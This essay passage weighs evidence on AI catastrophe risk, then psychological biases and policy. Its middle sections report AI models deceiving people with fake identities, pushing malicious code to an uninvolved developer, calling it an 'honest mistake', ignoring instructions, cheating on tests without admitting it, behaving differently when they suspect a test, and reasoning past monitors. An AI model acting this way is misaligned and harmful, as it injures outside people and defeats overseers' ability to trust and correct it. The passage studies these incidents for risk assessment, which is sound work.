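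AI can speed up a laboratory without replacing anyone in it, though. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining this for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

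Lambert argues that self-improvement is lossy, which implies that friction will reduce gains like these. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz, one of the more alarmed commentators, thinks AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year, and that everyone would then probably die.

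In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the pace of progress doubles only once, three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if it doubles every year, they will bring 14 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8). One measured doubling fits either pattern, so the next few measurements will be much more informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure, so those measurements may also be less precise.

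In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Cotra describes as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. The two findings are consistent because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

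The companies themselves are uneasy about the pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents now produce more than three days of research output for each day its human staff work. When OpenAI published this figure, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and compulsory safety rules.

The evidence on what AI systems can do therefore supports the fear more than it did a year earlier. It is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that progress will accelerate out of control.

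### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The clearest case of harmful conduct that nobody had asked for came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking challenge, which was to find protected data inside a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, the institute gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. Its *Incident Report* describes what followed.

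In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, so it looked for another way in through public software. It chose a project run by a real developer unconnected to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the code and invented several people to press the developer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer then warned that the code was malicious. The model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to put the malicious code back. The project's developer never accepted the change.

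AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs, but an action that happens once in fifty runs could easily be absent from a sample that small. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

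The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut everything down within about an hour. The institute has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

There is a good case for calling this a contained fault. The public can't use these models with the filters off. AISI had given the agents internet access, and none tried to break out of the test environment. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the challenge look impossible without breaking the rules. The developer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only inside a secure, isolated system.

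Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and it also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It also judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being vigilant. A less careful developer might have accepted the code.

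Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), confirms that nine of the model's 43 runs affected real people and organisations. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a different test.

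### What happened when researchers replayed the attack

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it was simply mistaken, telling it that they were real people should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI. They restarted the task from just before the model submitted its malicious code, using a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers expanded this summary with up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no part in the test.

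After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it returned to the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

A plain instruction stopped the attack 22 times out of 25, as a sceptic can fairly point out. But it failed the other three times, and most employers would dismiss a worker who ignored such an instruction that often.

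The model's arguments for treating the developer as simulated were often poor. For example, it concluded that an AI ran the project because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human developers use such assistants. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards models for finishing tasks, though their evidence is only indirect.

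Bad arguments of this kind also make models harder to supervise. Companies increasingly use automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, and a monitor may accept a false but reassuring explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the earlier incident for this reason.

Mythos 5 had the worst result, but six of the seven models in the replay often continued an attack that they described, when asked, as harmful to real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception.

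Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to finish the task it had been given, and none of this suggests that it sought power or survival for its own sake. That is some comfort, but the theoretical argument for loss of control depends on an AI treating the limits people set as obstacles to its goal, not on it seeking power, and Mythos 5 did treat limits that way on a small scale.

### Whether newer models behave better

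The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each had a clear target and outsiders the models were supposed to leave alone. This table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
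| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, the company suggests that better training may have contributed. That explanation would make the July incident look like an ordinary fault that engineers found and largely fixed. AISI isn't sure, because the newer models' reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect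 one.

OpenAI's models, by contrast, went from 0% to 7% to 32% as they became more capable. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI describes the model creating fake identities to deceive developers. But in 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning also correctly described its tool results as fabricated. It may have acted more freely because it thought nobody real could get hurt.

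A model will probably look safer than it is if it responds as if its conduct is being judged, but it may look more dangerous than it is if it responds as if its victims are imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad conduct in simulations as important evidence, partly because some models describe real work as a simulation.

GPT-5.5's score of 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. It might have scored differently with an easier target.

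### How common such conduct is

AI models often commit minor misconduct in tests. In July, AISI reported that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Serious misconduct seems to be much rarer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic later raised the count to four. In each case the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the test to the real internet. Anthropic then searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The review found the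 same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is the best available evidence that such incidents are rare, but it comes from a company using its own model to search its own records for a kind of misconduct it already knew about.

Other tests have had reassuring results. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. However, when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6, and AISI couldn't rule out that the models had noticed they were being tested.

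In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, outside any hacking test run by safety specialists. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Although the effects were small, the government could not have contained the fault before September, when it first heard about the breach. The breach had also already happened when AISI wrote in August that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

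### How AI gets access

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect people to keep control partly by giving AI no more access than a task requires. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this works badly when people are careless. AISI had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, so the model didn't have to escape from anything. In Anthropic's four incidents, the connection was an accident. If organisations that specialise in testing dangerous AI make such mistakes, hospitals and electricity companies probably will too.

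These mistakes are fairly easy to correct, though. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, and it is building monitors that can block an agent while it works. It admitted that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

The access agents gained in the known incidents of 2026 was also far from enough to cause a collapse. Access to a public software project is a plausible first step towards something worse, because thousands of companies may install its code. But an attacker would still have to get from there into the control systems of electricity grids in many countries, and stay there while engineers tried to remove it.

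Commercial pressure will probably widen agents' access anyway, because an agent that has to ask permission for every step saves its owner little time. OpenAI already lets agents complete hours of research without help. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI says one reason to study the July incident is that people increasingly give AI long tasks without supervising it.

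### How well defences have held

Criminals and spies test the world's computer defences every day, so there is plenty of evidence about how those defences perform. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

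That assessment supports the sceptics' view that ordinary defences also work against AI. But people have to use those defences, and many organisations don't. Faster attacks also leave less time to install a fix after someone finds a flaw.

By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, mostly because AI helped to find them. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers therefore haven't become better at using the average flaw. But defenders have roughly twice as many exploited flaws to deal with, because 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700.

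The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. This is a cautious standard, and it doesn't mean the models would have helped much.

One of the few large experiments found little benefit from using AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core series, compared with 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but that could also have been chance.

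The result suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have that skill, or about the far more capable models of late 2026. Unlike computer defences, which face attacks every day, defences against an engineered pandemic have never faced an attack. This may be because such attacks are hard to carry out, or only because very few people have tried.

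### What would distinguish an early sign from a contained fault

The two readings make different predictions, so later evidence can help to choose between them.

| What to watch | If worse is to come | If the faults are containable | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct in tests that models don't recognise as tests | Newer models attack about as often as Mythos 5 did | Newer models still hold back | Unknown |
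| Serious incidents per million tasks in ordinary use | The rate rises as models improve | The rate falls as developers fix causes | No independent count |
| Purpose of the misconduct | Agents gather money, computing power or access that no task needs | Agents break rules to finish tasks | Mostly breaking rules to finish tasks |
| Time before anyone notices | It grows as agents conceal more | It shrinks as monitoring improves | Three days in the UK test, months before Australia's government knew |
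| Attacks on well-defended organisations | More of them succeed | Basic precautions still stop nearly all | Basic precautions still stop nearly all |

The first row matters most and is the hardest to fill in. Researchers would have to build tests that a model can't tell from real work, and more capable models will be better at telling the difference. They could instead examine records of real work, but only the companies have them. Outside investigators with full access could compare how models behave in tests and in real work. METR's independent review of the UK incident is a first step.

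### From present systems to stronger ones

The fact that AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophe is consistent with the fear being either proportionate or an overreaction, because Hubinger and most others who fear a catastrophe expect it to come from systems far more capable than today's.

The *Challenger* disaster shows how a good record can mislead. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the O-ring seals, but they had held. In one case the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials took this to mean they had a safety factor of three. In his appendix to the official report, Richard Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so another flight might easily bring deeper erosion.

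AISI's incident is similar in one respect. A person stopped the malicious code when it was close to being accepted, but nobody fully understands why Mythos 5 attacked or why newer models don't, so the successful defence is weak evidence that a stronger model would be stopped. But NASA kept flying with the same seals, whereas AISI and Anthropic changed their procedures within weeks.

The more surprising the incidents would be if alignment were easy, the more they should raise anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a person thinks such misconduct was 90% likely by now if advanced AI is heading for catastrophe, and 45% likely if it isn't, because early versions of safe technologies also go wrong. The incidents then double that person's odds of catastrophe. Someone who began with a 5% risk should move to about 9.5%, and someone who began at 0.1% to about 0.2%. Both should be more worried, but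 they will still disagree almost as much as they did before.

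## Psychological biases that inflate fear and biases that suppress it

People often blame each other's psychology when they see the same evidence but their estimates of the risk differ almost fiftyfold. Sceptics say that films and viral posts have frightened the public. People who fear a catastrophe reply that the human mind copes badly with a danger so large and new. Psychologists have found biases that inflate fear and biases that suppress it, but mostly in experiments on things like floods, pollution and electric shocks. Some of these biases apply to AI much better than others.

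### Examples that come easily to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. This shortcut, the *availability heuristic*, usually works because common things are easier to remember. It fails when examples come to mind for another reason, such as news coverage. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes a 1978 study in which people estimated the number of deaths from various causes. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. Researchers later counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the papers' selective reporting, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

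The availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, could distort judgement of AI risk in either direction. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so people often think of a film instead. Yudkowsky complains that journalists bring up the *Terminator* films as if they were historical cases. But the lack of a real example can also make extinction seem less likely than it is.

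*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a chemical weapon. Some versions followed a single victim, while others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but the single-victim versions raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The story that raised concern most was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one not based on a real news report. Picturing something that has never happened can therefore make people more worried, though the study doesn't show how long the worry lasts.

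Availability also makes the Harvard study harder to interpret. Kestin and Soares think their audience was updating its beliefs, partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). But an hour spent imagining extinction could also raise both estimates and confidence, especially among newcomers. Testing an equally vivid talk with much weaker arguments would help separate the two explanations.

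### How a cascade spreads a warning

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how many people using this shortcut at once can produce an *availability cascade*, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads people to repeat it more often. People who know little about a subject take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. They may also go along with a popular view, or keep quiet, to avoid disapproval.

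Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old canal that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and frightening stories in the local paper led a resident, Lois Gibbs, to start a campaign. In 1980 a study found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Somebody leaked it before peer review, and it reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Scientists later discredited the study, but by then President Carter had ordered 700 families to be relocated, in addition to the 239 the state had already agreed to move. Congress passed a law to clean up waste sites and had allocated $13.6 billion to the work by 1994.

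Kuran and Sunstein considered it unproven that the waste had ever put anyone at significant risk. Their conclusion now looks less secure, because New York health researchers reported in 2011 that children born in the neighbourhood before the evacuation had been premature more often than expected.

A cascade can form even when everyone reasons well. Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what the people before them decided. If the first two believe the warning, the third should believe it too, even if their own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after them faces the same choice. Since nobody's decision after the first two depends on their own clue, the cascade grows in the same way whether the warning is true or false.

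The first two people will both be right 49% of the time and both be wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel each other out and the process starts again. A cascade is therefore right about 84% of the time, which makes it only as reliable as two clues that agree, even if a million more people join it.

Dana joined such a cascade when she took her 10% from Hubinger, which was sensible for a pharmacy manager. Kuran and Sunstein don't think cascades are always harmful. They say campaigns to start one often bring social benefits by drawing attention to neglected problems.

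### Three resignations and their audiences

Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Jan Leike's in 2024 and about 100 times as many as Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the count for Sharma's post covers only the first 48 hours. Audience size doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, while Coxon had worked on pretraining.

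Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the public for Coxon's message. Polls showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September more than 70% of Americans opposed having one nearby. This anger may well have helped, but it doesn't explain how the three audiences ranked in size. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and had the smallest audience, whereas Leike had six times as many views before there was much backlash.

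Coxon's colleagues Hubinger and Marks also backed him in public, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". In the model's terms, all three have clues of their own, so their support is evidence that Coxon was right. It is weaker evidence than three independent opinions, because they work for the same company and have probably heard many of the same arguments. The millions who then shared the post showed politicians that the public was interested, but added almost nothing to the case that he was right.

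Luck may explain much of the rest. A post can spread widely because X's algorithm happens to promote it early or because a popular account shares it, and only X has the records that would show whether this happened.

Social pressure may have changed what people said as well as what they believed. The senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would say so only anonymously. Before September, social pressure may instead have discouraged people from voicing alarm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers did the same, some of the sudden alarm in September came from people who had been worried for years and now felt able to say so.

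### Vivid outcomes and neglected odds

When an outcome stirs strong feelings, people tend to focus on how bad it would be and neglect how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a risk. To avoid losing $20, the median person would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%, roughly in line with the expected loss. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the median person would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, an increase of about 43% for a risk 99 times as high.

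Emotion can also make people more eager to avoid a risk that hasn't changed. Reason's *Fear Factor* describes a study in which students would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional story about cancer.

But people who neglect probability may also ignore a danger. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about one in four million, though the risk over a lifetime of trips is far from trivial. People seem to class things as either "safe" or "unsafe", so a single alarming post could move AI from "safe" to "unsafe" even if it gave them little reason to change their estimate of the risk.

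This bias may not apply to extinction. Most people can imagine an electric shock, but the death of everyone may be too abstract to stir much feeling. Researchers could test this by telling one group that the risk from AI is 1% and another that it is 10%, then asking both how much they would pay to remove the risk.

Sunstein also accepts, as an exception, that it may be reasonable to concentrate on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy, so anyone who agrees with them can't easily accuse the public of ignoring the odds.

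### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many dangers on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. Two groups of qualities stood out. People feel *dread* of dangers that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and they find a danger *unknown* if it is new, invisible or poorly understood. In results Slovic published in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The League's members ranked X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them seventh. According to *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015), dangers that score high on both groups of qualities are very likely to become a subject of public debate, while people often underestimate those that score low.

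AI presumably scores high on both of Slovic's factors, dread and unfamiliarity. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applied his approach to AI by having roughly 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic experts rate 71 possible developments. The experts generally saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did.

That study and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) both start from the common finding that people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it is less useful. One explanation is that people judge both risk and usefulness from a general good or bad feeling about the technology. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which telling people only about a technology's benefits made them think it less risky, and the link between the two judgements was stronger when they had to answer quickly.

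This is a poor way to judge AI, whose risks and benefits probably rise together. A system that could design a cure for a disease might also be able to design the disease. Yudkowsky admits he made the same mistake early on, when he expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. This way of judging can suppress fear of AI as easily as inflate it, depending on whether a person likes AI.

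Dread isn't necessarily a mistake either. In the nuclear study, the experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths per year, while the public gave more weight to how bad an accident could be. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006), a reply to Sunstein, argues that public judgements of risk also express cultural values, which an expert's cost-benefit analysis can leave out. The dispute over AI is about how bad things could get, and the number of deaths AI has caused so far can't settle that.

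### Expecting things to go on as before

*Normalcy bias* is the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the past, even when there are signs that it won't. Yudkowsky cites a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst that could happen. Dams can make this worse because they stop the small floods, so people take fewer precautions and average yearly damage rises. Companies that quickly fix minor faults in AI systems could create a similar false sense of security.

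People also look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke began to enter a room where people were sitting. People who were alone left to report it 75% of the time. In groups of three people who knew nothing about the experiment, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. When one such person sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the figure fell to 10%. Each person glances at the others while trying to look calm, sees calm faces, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Reassurance that spreads this way is no more reliable than a cascade of fear.

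The comparison with AI is imperfect because the people in that room could see the smoke and had an easy way to respond. A voter who carries on as normal despite warnings about AI may not know what else to do. Expecting things to continue as they are is also usually right, so the habit is hard to criticise before a disaster happens.

### Insensitivity to scale

People's concern grows far more slowly than the size of a problem. In a 1993 study that Yudkowsky describes, three groups said how much extra tax they would accept to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird and put a price on how that image makes them feel. Another study found a similar pattern with human lives, where a 600-fold increase in the risk from chlorinated drinking water only quadrupled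 what people would pay to reduce it.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people think extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives. In the study, 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States ranked three outcomes, in which a catastrophe killed nobody, 80% of humanity or everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The table shows how many chose the difference between 80% and everyone dying, and so thought extinction uniquely bad.

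| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| The future would be long and extremely good | 77% | 67% |

The reminder roughly doubled the figures, so many people had apparently not considered the future until prompted. But those who kept their answer weren't necessarily biased. If what matters is harm to people alive today, killing 80% of them is most of the loss that extinction would cause. For the same reason, many people may regard a collapse that kills billions as nearly as bad as extinction.

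More recent experiments suggest that people's priorities depend little on their own estimates of the risk. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century from any cause at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, some first considered a risk to a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than the other participants did.

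A short lesson in multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences didn't change people's priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. A campaign to correct public estimates, in either direction, might therefore have little effect on what people want governments to do. But these studies weren't about AI in particular, and some people may reasonably put present suffering first.

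### Exponential growth and thoughts of death

People tend to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage. If something doubles every year, it will be about 1,000 times larger after ten years. Someone who expected the first year's increase to repeat every year would predict that it would be only 11 times larger. In experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew this way. It wasn't unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct one, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

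In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues think this bias makes warnings about self-improving AI feel unrealistic. The forecasting record fits their view, since the public and the superforecasters both underestimated AI's recent progress. But the bias suppresses a justified fear only if AI will improve exponentially for long enough, which they take for granted. If friction slows self-improvement, as Lambert expects, people who assume exponential growth will continue will overestimate AI's progress.

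Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people avoid the subject of extinction because it reminds them of their own death. They rely on *terror management theory*, which holds that such reminders make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. The theory is less secure than they suggest. In 2022, Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories, with about 2,200 participants, had failed to reproduce one of its classic results.

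In their own survey, Trippenbach and colleagues repeatedly asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of four messages about AI. In total, 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. This shows that extinction is a weak theme for mobilising the public, which is their aim. It is much weaker evidence that people avoid thinking about death, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and people in focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. People may ignore extinction mainly because it is hard to relate to their own lives.

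### Money and standing

People with something to gain from a conclusion tend to find the evidence for it more convincing. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. They could earn money by correctly guessing what the judge had awarded, but the plaintiffs' guesses were still about $14,500 higher on average than the defendants'. Pairs who learned their roles only after reading the file were much more likely to agree on a settlement.

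Most AI researchers weigh the arguments about catastrophe after taking the job, much like people who read a case file already knowing which side they are on. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares the industry with tobacco companies that denied the dangers of smoking. He adds that AI may threaten researchers' sense of their own worth, which would give them another reason to dismiss it. But a safety researcher's salary and reputation may depend just as much on the danger being real.

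Financial interest also does little to predict who worries about AI. If it made people play down the danger, the senior staff with the most shares should be the least worried, but Marks says they are the most concerned. Some critics reply that fear is good advertising. If money could explain both calm and alarm in the same executive, it can't show which is mistaken.

### When a charge of bias is worth making

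Explaining why someone believes something doesn't show that it is false. A doctor can learn nothing about a patient's temperature from a thermometer stuck at 39°C, but the patient may still have a fever. Similarly, if 45% of Americans would be concerned about extinction whether or not the danger was real, their concern would be no evidence of danger, and someone who had put the risk at 5% on other grounds would have no reason to change that estimate. Price's argument about the burden of proof would also be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on why ordinary people are afraid.

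Knowing about biases can make people worse at judging evidence. Yudkowsky cites experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable students were more prone to biased reasoning because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. He warns that every true idea people find uncomfortable will seem to them to fit some psychological error, and advises them to show where an opponent is factually wrong before explaining the opponent's psychology. His essay is mostly about biases that suppress fear, so readers have good reason to apply this advice to it too.

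A claim of bias is informative when it predicts something we wouldn't expect if people were following the evidence. For example, if news coverage drives the fear, concern should rise and fall with the headlines and depend little on what AI can do. YouGov's polls since 2023 show that Americans' concern about extinction hasn't closely followed AI's abilities. This is fair evidence that something else affects their concern, although people who already expected rapid progress in 2023 had no reason to become more worried when it came.

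The evidence that concern follows coverage is less clear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites research by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years even as warnings increased. But Trippenbach and Scala, of the same foundation, say various polls show this concern steady at about 60%. Coxon's post offers a better test. If YouGov's usual question shows a jump in concern after September 2026 that fades by the following autumn, while AI keeps improving and no new reassurance appears, publicity was probably the main cause of the jump.

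Doubt can be tested in the same way. A sceptic who was calm because powerful AI seemed decades away should have become less calm as those forecasts failed. If they are just as calm but now give a different reason, bias becomes a much more plausible explanation. AI researchers may have done something like this in 2023, when they expected powerful AI much sooner than before but didn't raise their estimate of the risk. However, a sceptic who was always calm because people could switch AI off has less reason to change, since faster progress doesn't by itself show that switching it off will fail.

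People who fear a catastrophe should have to pass an equivalent test. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018, but by 2006 he was calling that forecast "complete gibberish". If serious incidents become rarer as models grow more capable, even in tests that the models can't recognise as tests, people who expect AI to escape control should become less afraid. If they don't, they could be criticised on the same grounds as sceptics who never change their minds.

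## Whether fear of catastrophe distorts policy

Critics say that fear of an AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, leads governments to make harmful rules, and strengthens the companies or states that control AI. Each claim needs its own evidence. All three could be true even if the danger is real, because people can respond badly to a genuine threat.

### The distraction hypothesis

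The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Huw Price criticised took this view. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues similarly that, because research resources are limited, more urgent harms should come first.

In the best test so far, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

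In each study, three groups read five headlines and the opening lines of the stories. The first group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second only about its immediate dangers, and the third only about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

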